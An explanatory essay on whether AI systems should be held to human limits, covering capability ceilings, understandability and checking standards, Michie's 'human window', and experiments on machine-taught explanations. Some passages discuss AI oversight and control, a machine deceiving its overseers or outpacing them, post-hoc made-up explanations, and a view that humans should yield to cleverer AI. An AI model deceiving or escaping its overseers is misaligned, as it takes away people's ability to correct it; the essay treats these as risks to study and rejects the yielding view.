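# Should AI be kept within human limits? The case for and against machines that people can understand

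## What it means to hold machines to a human standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people use their intelligence for, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or playing chess. At some of these tasks the best programs now beat the best people, and they often reach their answers in ways their builders cannot trace. Some people conclude that AI systems should stay within human limits, because otherwise nobody will be able to correct them. Others reply that human limits are accidents of biology and a poor measure for machines.

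The two sides often have different rules in mind. One rule is that a machine must be no cleverer than a person, and another is that a person must be able to follow what it did. A machine can obey either rule while breaking the other. We need a few terms to tell such rules apart.

### How the machines work

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units, loosely similar to brain cells. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine what the network does with an input. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The largest models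 train on billions or trillions of examples.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe an image network in which early layers can respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers can combine those into faces or objects. No programmer wrote these features in. Engineers can read every weight, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone what the weights do together, and Bengio and colleagues judge that people still understand the inner workings of these models poorly. A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

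In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Training on ratings favours answers that people like, while an automatic test rewards anything that passes it, including behaviour that no person has demonstrated. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Many recent language models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text they generate and use in reaching an answer.

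Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) divides it into a normative problem (which values a system should have) and a technical one (how to implement them). Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so researchers often settle for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align. The simplest definition in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) counts an AI as aligned if it does what people want. A good calculator would meet that definition, and so would an obedient machine that nobody understands. We can therefore call a system aligned without knowing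 whether it meets any particular human standard.

Oversight is people's ability to judge, correct and stop a machine. It becomes difficult when people cannot evaluate the machine's output, and the problem of supervising such a machine is called scalable oversight. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and do. Some writers also use the word for how well people understand a given model.

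### Five standards that share a name

A *capability ceiling* is a rule that a machine may not be more able than people, either at a single task or in general. A ceiling on every task would outlaw the pocket calculator, so defenders of the idea usually mean something broader. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep The Future Human*, would bar systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow general systems that stay at human level, and narrow tools that are superhuman, meaning better than the best people at a stated task. Casper and colleagues use the same three dimensions. They count AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as easy to control because it has neither autonomy nor generality, although it is extremely good at one thing. They also propose "intelligence-bounded systems", a milder idea than a ban, in which a system's intelligence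 is matched to the difficulty and danger of its job, since many requests do not need the most capable model.

A *likeness standard* is a rule that a machine should think with human-like concepts or have human-like motives, which are separate demands. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, grants that people will find it harder to predict how alien motives apply in a given case. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. So a machine can come to share some human concepts without being required to, and still perform better than any human at the task.

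An *understanding standard* is a rule that a specified person must be able to follow how the machine reached its result. Someone can hold this standard and still reject a ceiling. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) sets out a programme for Microsoft AI, the division he led, and describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance. Yet according to Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he insists that people remain able to control models in language they understand, rather than in the columns of numbers the models compute with. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) presents interpretability as a requirement for systems that people can audit, trust and control, and calls alignment without it "a matter of hope".

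An *approval standard* is a rule that a machine may do only what people would do themselves or would endorse beforehand. Its most familiar form is the "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. What people would endorse can differ a good deal from what they would do themselves, since a manager may endorse a plan she would never have thought of.

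A *checking standard* requires that people be able to confirm that a result is right, whether or not they follow how the machine found it. A locksmith's customer can see that the door opens without knowing how locks work. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) distinguish checking from understanding in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, since people can verify a result and still not understand it. People can also understand a method but be unable to check its result, as with a two-line formula for next year's inflation, which is easy to follow but can't be confirmed until next year.

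### Five cases

The table applies each standard to five cases. The verdicts are rough, and a reader could argue with several of them.

| Case | Capability ceiling | Likeness | Understanding | Approval | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Breaks it at arithmetic, not in general | Fails | Meets, for anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic | Meets | Meets: redo the sum |
| Chess move that wins for reasons no player sees | Breaks it at chess, not in general | Partly: familiar concepts, unfamiliar use | Fails at the board, may pass after study | Fails: players would choose another move | Partly: the win is visible, but not whether another move was better |
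| Machine-checked proof nobody follows | Breaks it if no mathematician could have found the proof | Unclear | Fails | Meets if people endorsed the theorem and the rules beforehand | Meets, if people trust the checking program |
| Accurate but opaque medical classifier | Depends on how accurate doctors are | Unknown | Fails | Meets only where doctors agree with it | Slowly, through later tests and outcomes |
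| Gifted human colleague | Meets, unless the ceiling is the average person | Meets | Partly: gives reasons, but the brain stays hidden | Often fails | Depends on the work |

Limiting machines to human-level ability and requiring that people can understand them are separate constraints, and a machine can meet either one without the other. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but people have no trouble understanding it. A medical classifier that is exactly as accurate as a good doctor stays within the limit on ability but may still be completely opaque.

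The chess case has a close counterpart in real play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which most players would continue their attack by taking on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, planning to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to the paper, this is the only plan that keeps the advantage. The move fails an approval standard if approval means "what people would do", but it could pass if approval means "what people would endorse beforehand", because a player might have agreed to let the machine play whatever wins.

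Gifted colleagues are a difficult case for anyone who rejects the classifier because its computations can't be traced. People rely on such colleagues all the time, though nobody can trace the computations in their brains. One possible reason to treat the two differently is that people guess well at a colleague's motives because they have similar ones. Another is that a colleague can answer follow-up questions and take the blame. Neither reason depends on seeing the inner workings, so each would need a separate argument.

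### Understandable to whom, and about what

Several cells in the table say "partly" or "depends", and in the understanding column the reason is that the standard is incomplete as stated. Whether somebody's understanding is adequate, Zhu and colleagues argue, depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose. They propose that engineers write an understanding requirement down much as they would any other requirement, with the following entries:

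- the rationale, meaning why anyone wants the understanding;
- the recipient;
- the object, meaning what the recipient should understand;
- the scope and depth;
- the support the recipient may use;
- the evidence that the recipient has understood, where a test is appropriate;
- the budget of time and other resources;
- the conditions for revising the requirement, and who may do so.

Whether the queen move is understandable depends on who has to understand it. Schut and colleagues gave four top grandmasters example positions to study, and afterwards the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had before. "No player sees why" therefore described players who had not yet been taught, though it might always be true of a club player. A group can also be the one that has to understand. No one person in an engineering firm understands a whole aircraft, and Zhu and colleagues accept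 collective understanding provided that members can find each other's expertise, combine it and examine their disagreements.

What people are expected to understand matters at least as much. The grandmasters learned why a plan works on the chessboard, but not how AlphaZero's network computed the move. Likewise, a scientist may use a model to understand a disease even if the model's internal arithmetic stays obscure, as long as evidence connects its results to the disease. In AI development, Casper and colleagues report that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand the oversight system itself. A requirement that covers only the AI being overseen would miss this problem.

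How deeply a person needs to understand a machine depends on their job. An engineer who has to repair a faulty system must be able to locate the fault and justify the repair, while its operator may need only to work within its limits and recognise when to call a specialist. In either role, a feeling of clarity is poor evidence of understanding, because a satisfying explanation can be false.

Aids such as logs, tests, and simpler models that engineers fit to a complicated model's behaviour extend what a person can follow. A simpler model can mislead outside the range in which somebody has compared it with the original, and agreement within that range does not prove that it represents the real mechanism in the world. Time may be the tightest constraint. A machine can finish a job long before anyone has learned how it was possible, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that in many settings people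 could learn alongside the work, from records and simulations. When a person must make an immediate decision that requires understanding, they have to learn beforehand.

A complete requirement for the medical classifier might be that a radiologist on duty, given the scan and a heat map but no help from the manufacturer, can identify within five minutes which features of the scan produced a warning. The radiologist must do this well enough to catch warnings caused by a flaw in the scanner. A system that fails this test might pass if the radiologist had a week and a research team, and one that passes might fail if the patient had to do it instead. "Humans must be able to understand it" doesn't specify who must understand the machine, or with how much time and help, so two people can agree on the slogan and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

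Zhu and colleagues distinguish four reasons for wanting people to understand. Understanding can help them work out what to pursue, act effectively, govern collective choices, or satisfy their curiosity. The paper is mainly concerned with what remains of these reasons once AI produces and verifies results more reliably than people could. The usual case for human limits concerns an earlier stage, when people still need to catch and correct a machine's errors, so it rests mainly on effective action.

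### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for human limits has four premises.

1. People must be able to correct powerful machines. This premise is about oversight and does not yet need any of the five standards.
2. People can correct a machine only if they can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. This needs the checking standard. For actions that nobody can undo, people must judge before the machine acts, and there the premise also leans on the approval standard.
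3. People can tell good decisions from bad only if the machine stays within what people understand. This needs the understanding standard. Someone who wants a capability ceiling needs a stronger premise, namely that people can understand only machines no more able than themselves.
4. The loss of capability is worth bearing. How much this premise has to carry depends on the standard. A ceiling at a given task gives up every improvement on human performance at that task, by definition. An understanding standard gives up only those improvements for which nobody can find a method that the stated person can follow.

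The conclusion is that machines should stay within what people understand.

The case against has three.

1. Human limits come from biology. As people usually state it, this is a remark about human ability, so it bears on the capability ceiling. It extends to the likeness standard if human concepts and motives have the same origin.
2. A limit with that origin gives no reason to impose it on a machine. This too targets the ceiling and the likeness standard, because both use the human being as a measure of what the machine should be.
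3. Imposing the limit forfeits valuable results. This can apply to any of the five standards, in very different amounts. Zhu and colleagues, who want more human understanding, grant a version of it themselves: confining a system to a method that people easily understand may compromise the task.

The conclusion is that nobody should hold machines to human limits.

The two arguments hardly conflict as set out here, because the case for limits concerns what people can understand and the case against mostly concerns what they can do. A person could accept all seven premises and reject the ceiling, yet still require that somebody be able to follow the machine's steps. To challenge that requirement, the critic has to extend the point about biology to understanding. This is easy to do, since human memory and attention are products of evolution as much as human arithmetic is, and it seems odd to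 let the size of a person's working memory decide which methods a machine may use. The defender can reply that the limit now describes the person who must correct the machine, and that person's memory is small whatever the reason for it. The British computer scientist Donald Michie based his case on a limit of this kind, and he called the range of computation and memory use that a human mind can follow the "human window".

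## Donald Michie's case for machines that people can follow

Michie's argument for the human window starts from accidents in ordinary industry. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, recall that 100 to 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and that a presidential commission traced the operators' mistakes to confusion. They also describe a Dutch steel company that installed a highly automated rolling mill in 1975 and saw its output fall. The operators did not fully understand the programs controlling the mill, so they stood back, intervened too late and sometimes left the control posts empty.

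These stories support a weaker conclusion than Michie and Johnston draw from them. Clearer displays might have prevented much of the trouble in both places, and the consultants who studied the steel mill recommended displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions. Michie and Johnston want a more drastic change, to the way programs solve problems, and they argue for it mainly from the example of a chess program.

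### Thompson's table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented the program at a computing conference in Toronto. It played only one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. With correct play the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters normally expect to win it against anybody.

Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing this ending, so he had the computer work backwards through every possible position, about four million in all. Such a calculation starts with finished positions, where the rules of chess settle who has won. It then finds the positions from which a player can win in one move, then those in which every move by the opponent leads to one of these, and so on until every position has a result and a best move. Thompson stored the moves in a table, and the program played by looking up the current position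 and making the move listed beside it.

At the conference the program played the losing side and always chose the move that put off defeat the longest. The International Masters Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen. After many attempts neither had won, although every position they faced was winning.

Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection against the queen. The program repeatedly separated them when a narrow line of play let it hold out longest that way. Berliner and Day found the moves bizarre and asked what strategy lay behind them. Neither the program nor Thompson could explain it, and the answer to every question was "It's in the table." The table contained moves but not the goals, threats or plans that a chess master needs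 to make sense of an answer.

Michie and Johnston worry more about a machine's supervisors than about its opponents, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the perfect defender the masters faced was dangerous. They imagine a similar table of situations and actions running a factory or an air-traffic system. One day it does something that looks as strange as separating its king and rook. Two supervisors have to decide whether it has malfunctioned, but they can't tell a brilliant action from a malfunction, and if they ask the system, they get the same answer again. This illustrates the case for human limits, because the supervisors have the power to intervene but can't tell when they should.

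Michie and Johnston expected such tables to spread because computer memory was getting cheap and many problems are hard in one direction but easy in the other. Finding a square root is laborious, for example, but a schoolchild can square a long list of numbers and then look up roots by reading the list in reverse. The table's builder could explain exactly how each entry got there, but a user would learn very little from that explanation about why an answer was right.

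### Too shallow and too deep

Looking things up takes a lot of memory and hardly any calculation. A program can instead use little memory and a lot of calculation, searching ahead through its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Thompson's program Belle worked this way, examining several million future positions for each move. It had very little chess knowledge built in but could beat 499 out of every 500 chess players.

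When asked why it chose a move, a search program can print every line it considered, but the printout might have a hundred million branches, too many for anyone to read. Michie and Johnston therefore call exhaustive search too deep to follow, because it offers too much between question and answer, and look-up too shallow, because it offers too little. The human window is the narrow band between them, where a program uses roughly as much memory and calculation as a person can manage. They put human limits low, estimating that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory, makes about 18 mental discriminations a second, and needs about two seconds to reach a stored "chunk" of knowledge in long-term memory.

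Good concepts can replace a great deal of calculation, so a program's strength does not depend only on how far it searches ahead. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player can look for a win in two moves by trying every move, every reply and every answer to that reply. The player can instead look for a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, where a pair is two of the same player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs, so this method also finds the win, and a child can follow it.

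Michie's human window is a standard for whether people can understand a machine, and he did not intend it as a limit on what machines can do. He hoped that computers would find solutions that people had missed. He also explained that people fail to follow a machine because its method needs more memory or more calculation than they can manage.

If that account is right, the program has to hold its information in concepts that its users already have, and making the screen easier to use won't be enough. Michie and Johnston compare that to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower. The curve of the earth blocks the view, however good the telescope is.

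### The technomorph's question

Michie and Johnston have a "technomorph" argue the opposing view. He says brains and computers are good at different things, so the best method for one will not be the best for the other. The world chess champion can't examine a million positions in his head, and a leading meteorologist can't solve partial differential equations in hers, but the technomorph sees no reason for a programmer to copy their defects.

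They grant that he is right if the only aim is to use the machine efficiently. But people also have to be able to work with the program, and a method that suits the machine perfectly will not suit the human brain, which has much less storage and speed. When the two aims conflict, they write, "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They think society can afford this because machines keep getting cheaper relative to people.

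This reply rests on the assumption that a transparent program would need only a little more computing time to reach the same answer. But in Thompson's ending, a program that obeyed the masters' rule about the king and rook would have defended worse in exactly the positions where the table's moves broke it, and more hardware would not have helped. The reply also won't satisfy somebody who thinks the human level is an arbitrary place to stop.

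Michie and Johnston are happy for some programs to remain black boxes, such as one that schedules jobs better than a project director could, since the director has little reason to argue with it. They would insist on an open box when a problem is so difficult that people and the machine have to work on it together, or when lives or the economy depend on the decision. In their medical example, doctors had a potentially life-saving program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, but it could not explain its answers, and they used it only under pressure from higher authority. Michie and Johnston take this as a reason to build programs that explain themselves, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. The example could also support continuing to press doctors to use the unexplained program, since it might save lives.

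For factories, they propose that robots working in teams communicate in synthesised speech rather than by wire or radio, so that a human supervisor can listen in. The advantage is that the supervisor would hear the same signal the other robots act on, whereas an explanation given afterwards may have no connection with what caused the action. The chain of thought in current language models is similar, to the extent that the model depends on what it writes.

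They also suggest certification. Vehicle inspectors once checked only whether a car was roadworthy, and later began to check noise and fumes as well. Similarly, an authority might refuse to certify a computer system that many people depend on if nobody can understand its strategies, even if it performs well. The certificates would attest to "humanoid mentality", but the chapter offers no test for it.

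### Putting understanding to the test

Michie came closer to a test in 1988, when he sorted machine-learning systems into three classes.

- A *weak* system makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A *strong* system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for instance as written rules.
- An *ultra-strong* system also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied the same data on their own.

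*Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning in the weak class, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the strongest human players of the board game Go. The third class is the most interesting for oversight because it replaces the question of whether an explanation is clear with a measurable score. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that Michie did not say how to measure this score. About thirty years passed before anyone published a demonstration.

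In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues borrowed the idea of a school comprehension test. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which its members, after briefly studying the rules, can apply them to new cases. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short logical definitions of family relations, with meaningless labels instead of names like "grandparent", and answered seven questions about each. Students who worked out what a relation was did better. On "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. The definition of "ancestor" is short but refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so a rule's length is a poor guide to how hard people will find it.

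The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the logic of "grandparent" as a rule about reactions in an invented chemistry. A learning program called Metagol found the rule from a few examples. The researchers asked 22 students to find it from the same examples. Thirteen tried to write the rule down and one got it right, and the researchers left that student out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before seeing the program's rule and 5.24 after. These students had taken the test twice and might have improved through practice, but a second group of 21, who saw the rule without being asked to find it first, averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant.

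So a machine can find a rule that people miss and pass it on to them. But the rule was no harder than "grandparent", and every participant had a background in logic and Prolog, a logic-based programming language. All of them also received a correct rule, so the experiment didn't test whether people could notice an incorrect one, as Michie's two supervisors would need to.

### When a correct explanation does harm

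A correct explanation can also leave people worse off. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who studied the machine's explanation minus the average accuracy of people who studied only the examples. A negative result means the explanation did harm.

They then turn the human window into a "cognitive window" with two formal criteria. The first, on learning, is that an explanation does harm if it belongs to a space of possible rules too large for the learner to search. Suppose a rule has n clauses (separate if-then statements), each with at most j conditions, and the learner has p basic concepts and m templates for combining them. The number of candidate rules is then mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ. The limit for a group is the value of this formula at the largest n that everyone in the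 group can grasp. With the paper's values of four templates, two concepts and two conditions per clause, two clauses allow 1,024 candidates, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion.

The second condition is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem with the fewest concepts needed. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to handle while carrying out the rule step by step.

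Their first trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, which they attribute partly to the adults already knowing the game. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They all chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then repeated the original 15, rotated and flipped. During practice, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main comparison covers 58 people whose starting scores were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

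| Positions | The program's rule | What the explanation did | Ai and colleagues' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No clear effect | Using the rule saves no work |
| Win in two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better scores than without it (p = 0.028) | The rule meets both conditions |
| Win in three | A chain of seven clauses | Scores fell (p = 0.005) | The space of rules is too large |

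The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. Both results are fairly unlikely to be flukes, but they come from one small game with 29 people per group. A separate trial with 13 students was too small to be conclusive. The evidence for the first condition is also weaker than it looks in the table. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people can grasp (two for the online group, four for the students) from what participants wrote about their strategies in the same trials, so the harm in the bottom row is not an independent test of that limit.

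Even so, the bottom row counts against a simple version of Michie's programme. People who studied the explanation played worse, even though it was correct, came from the kind of program he favoured, and had been put into plain language and pictures.

Better teaching can help people understand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by merge sort, a method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Learners who studied merging before sorting understood more than those who studied sorting first, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into parts. Those who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

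Most recently, the group had language models write the explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. They then checked whether people could use the same strategy to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over studying alone, and short explanations by human experts helped only the learners who started out stronger. Yet three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated the machine-written explanations higher. The researchers call their results exploratory, but a certifying authority of the kind Michie wanted should hesitate to let language models judge what people will understand.

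### What depended on the programs of the time

In their 1984 book, Michie and Johnston confidently but wrongly predicted that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable if designers carried on as before. In the 1990s, Muggleton and Michie's *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* described machines that were still very hard to understand, yet more and more people used them. People evidently tolerate a lot of opacity when a machine is useful, so the case for machines that people can follow has to rest on the rarer occasions when somebody must overrule one.

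The proposed remedy depended heavily on the expert systems of the day, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. The 1984 book calls them only a start, and a problem soon appeared. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports tests at his own laboratory which showed that experts become less able to state their rules as the skill gets more complex. His answer was to let a program work the rules out from examples. For soybean diseases, this gave transparency without any loss of performance. A program learned from 307 diagnosed cases and then classified 375 of 376 new plants correctly. Rules drawn from a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, got 83 per cent, and 93 per cent after he had worked to improve them. Jacobsen adopted the machine's rules for his own use.

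The approach worked less well for chess endings. In 1978, Michie set a programming exercise for his class at Stanford. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor, solved it with a program that grew into ID3, which turns examples into a tree of yes-or-no and similar questions. Researchers applied ID3 to chess endings, and Ai and colleagues note that the trees became so complicated that chess experts struggled to understand them. Although each question in such a tree is readable, the whole tree is not. Even in the 1980s, written rules did not guarantee understanding, and they become harder to understand as the problem grows.

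The idea of a single line from look-up to search is also dated. It fits programs that use more memory to calculate less, or the reverse. A large neural network stores billions of weights and also performs billions of calculations, so it exceeds human limits on both memory and calculation, and trading one for the other would not bring it within those limits.

The window is also less fixed than the book implies. Michie and Johnston say that people's mental structures can't change, so the machines must. But Michie's own third criterion assumes that people can learn new concepts from a machine, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did. The number of items a person can hold in mind may be fixed, but learning changes how much fits into each item. For example, somebody who knows the idea of a "pair" can hold it in mind as one item, while somebody who doesn't has to remember several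 squares and a condition.

Michie later relaxed the demand that a whole program fit the window. Muggleton and Michie propose software in two layers, a readable one that people can question while the program runs and a fast one underneath that nobody needs to read. In their example, an electronic diary follows a readable rule such as "every Thursday except public holidays", while ordinary code draws the calendar. This design gives up much less performance, but it works only if the readable layer controls what the lower one does, as it does in the diary, where the rule produces the entries.

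A language model that explains its own answer comes with no such assurance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do research, and warns that a fluent explanation may be made up after the fact. Michie's test would not necessarily expose this, because a false account of how the machine reached its answer can still teach people a good method and raise their scores. The supervisors in the control room would be no better able to tell whether the machine had malfunctioned, even though they had learned more about the task.

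## Is the human level an arbitrary place to stop?

Michie's technomorph complained that a method suited to a brain will not suit a computer. Other critics of human limits argue more broadly that evolution produced the human level of ability by accident, so an engineer who can build past it has no reason to stop there.

### Where human limits come from

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, derives many familiar features of human intelligence from three limits. People have little time to learn, each has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

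People have to learn from few examples because their time is limited. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers to recognise one would not have survived long enough to learn, and even a lifetime is less than a million hours. People can learn from so little because they start with strong inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Engineers can often give a machine more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk non-stop for over 5,000 years to speak that many words.

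People split problems into parts because they lack computing power. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and their method fits in a short booklet. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every starting position, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table, like the one behind Thompson's chess ending. On this account, a machine with enough computation doesn't need intermediate goals and can plan straight through to the end, which is why Go experts sometimes could not tell what a program's individual moves were for.

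People get around the third shortage with language, teaching and writing. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to each other, so they may not need any of these.

Griffiths concludes only that AI systems should share human traits when they face the same constraints as people. They may have little data to learn from, as in cosmology, or have to adapt to a user quickly, before the user gives up on them. A critic can go further and argue that if the human way of thinking solves a problem most machines don't have, building it into them seems pointless.

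The critic can say much the same about the level of human ability. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, complains that people picture intelligence as a line running from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that the two are very close together on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines. He also says that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with one.

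Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", which evolution set under constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Computer designers face neither constraint. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

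These arguments make a good case that machines can surpass people, as they did at chess long ago, but they don't show how fast this will happen in general. Some people have inferred from Yudkowsky's picture that AI will pass through the human range very quickly, since the slowest and the sharpest human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this inference because nearly identical designs can perform very differently, just as a watch with one broken gear performs very differently from a working one. The human range may therefore be wide and take AI years to cross, but the top of it would still not be a natural place to stop.

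### From an accidental origin to no reason at all

The second premise of the case against human limits, that a limit with an accidental origin gives no reason to impose it on a machine, is false as a general rule. The range of pitches that people can hear is an accident of evolution too, but a fire alarm still has to sound within that range. Builders make doorways about two metres high because people have to walk through them, regardless of why people are the height they are.

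Defenders of human limits can say the same about oversight. People have to judge, correct and stop the machine, so it has to suit what people can do. The limit matters because of this relationship between the machine and its overseers, regardless of why human abilities evolved as they did.

The origin of the limit does matter in an argument against someone who thinks the human way is best in itself, or the mark of real intelligence. Brian Cheung, writing for the Poggio laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses roughly this kind of opponent in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026): researchers who judge a neural network by how closely its internal activity resembles a brain's. They call this resemblance "alignment", which here has nothing to do with whether a machine does what people want. Cheung grants that resemblance was a useful guide while machines were worse than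 people. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well.

Cheung thinks that past that point, resemblance becomes a restriction. His example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the move, and it helped AlphaGo win. He concludes that brain-like models should not set the limits of what machines may become, and that researchers should ask whether a machine achieves "the goals we care about", such as cures and discoveries. He exempts models that scientists build to explain the brain, since those have to resemble it.

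This is a persuasive argument against a likeness standard, at least as a way of getting more capable machines. But Cheung overstates it when he says that a machine that processes information exactly like a human is implicitly capped at the human level. Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" is a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A machine that took exactly the same steps as a person, but a thousand times faster, would outperform people at any task with a deadline.

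Cheung drops the human being as a model of how a machine should think, but his replacement still requires human overseers to judge whether the machine has achieved the goals people care about. In Go this is easy, because the rules determine who won and the game ends the same day. With a new drug it may take years, and with advice on how to run an economy people may never agree.

### How far the overseer's limits reach

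The argument from oversight is a reason to keep human limits on whatever has to pass between the machine and the person overseeing it, but not on the rest of the machine. Griffiths's third shortage applies here. Two machines can exchange their internal states directly, while a supervisor has to read, listen or look, so anything meant for the supervisor must come in a form and an amount that a person can take in.

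What the supervisor needs from the machine depends on the decision. If there is a quick independent test of the result, a checking standard is enough. For irreversible actions, the argument also supports an approval standard that requires people to endorse an action beforehand, but it gives no reason to restrict the machine to what they would do themselves. An understanding standard becomes necessary when people have no test and can't safely wait for the outcome, because then they have only the reasoning to go on. Michie and Johnston wanted an open box whenever lives or the economy depended on a decision. On this argument, high stakes alone don't make one necessary, since people can sometimes check a decision on which lives depend.

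A capability ceiling would follow only if people could not oversee machines more able than themselves. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes close to claiming this when he asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" But his essay also contains a good counterexample, a top chess program. No human could predict its moves, since anybody who could would be able to beat it, but it will only play chess. People can therefore foresee the range of things it will do, and control usually requires knowing that range rather than each specific action.

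General-purpose systems are more worrying because even the kinds of things they do can surprise their makers. That is a reason to limit how widely a machine acts. It may also justify capping a few abilities that would let a machine defeat its overseers, such as deceiving them, breaking into computers or improving itself. But it hardly justifies capping how well a machine can diagnose illness or predict the weather.

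A human-level machine might not be easy to oversee either. Aguirre points out that it would never tire, that its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned, and that more computing power would make it faster. Companies already have trouble catching a few dishonest employees of ordinary ability. Ten thousand copies of one such employee, working through the night, would be a much worse problem, even though each copy would be within the human-level limit.

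### Is it just prejudice?

The argument from oversight assumes that people should be the overseers. Someone might object that insisting on human overseers is prejudice if a machine has better judgement than people.

*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay prompted by programs that generate art, accepts that favoring humans is a bias and defends it. It argues against a view it attributes to a talk by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that people should make way for a cleverer AI as parents make way for their children. The essay replies that people value knowledge because it makes their lives better or because it is fun, not for its own sake, and that a book of wonderful theorems would be worthless in an empty universe. Being better at thinking therefore doesn't entitle a machine to replace anybody. On this view, preferring humans needs no deeper justification, and it differs from racism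 because racism diminishes other human beings. The author would still care about animals and friendly aliens because of "people-y qualities" that are hard to define.

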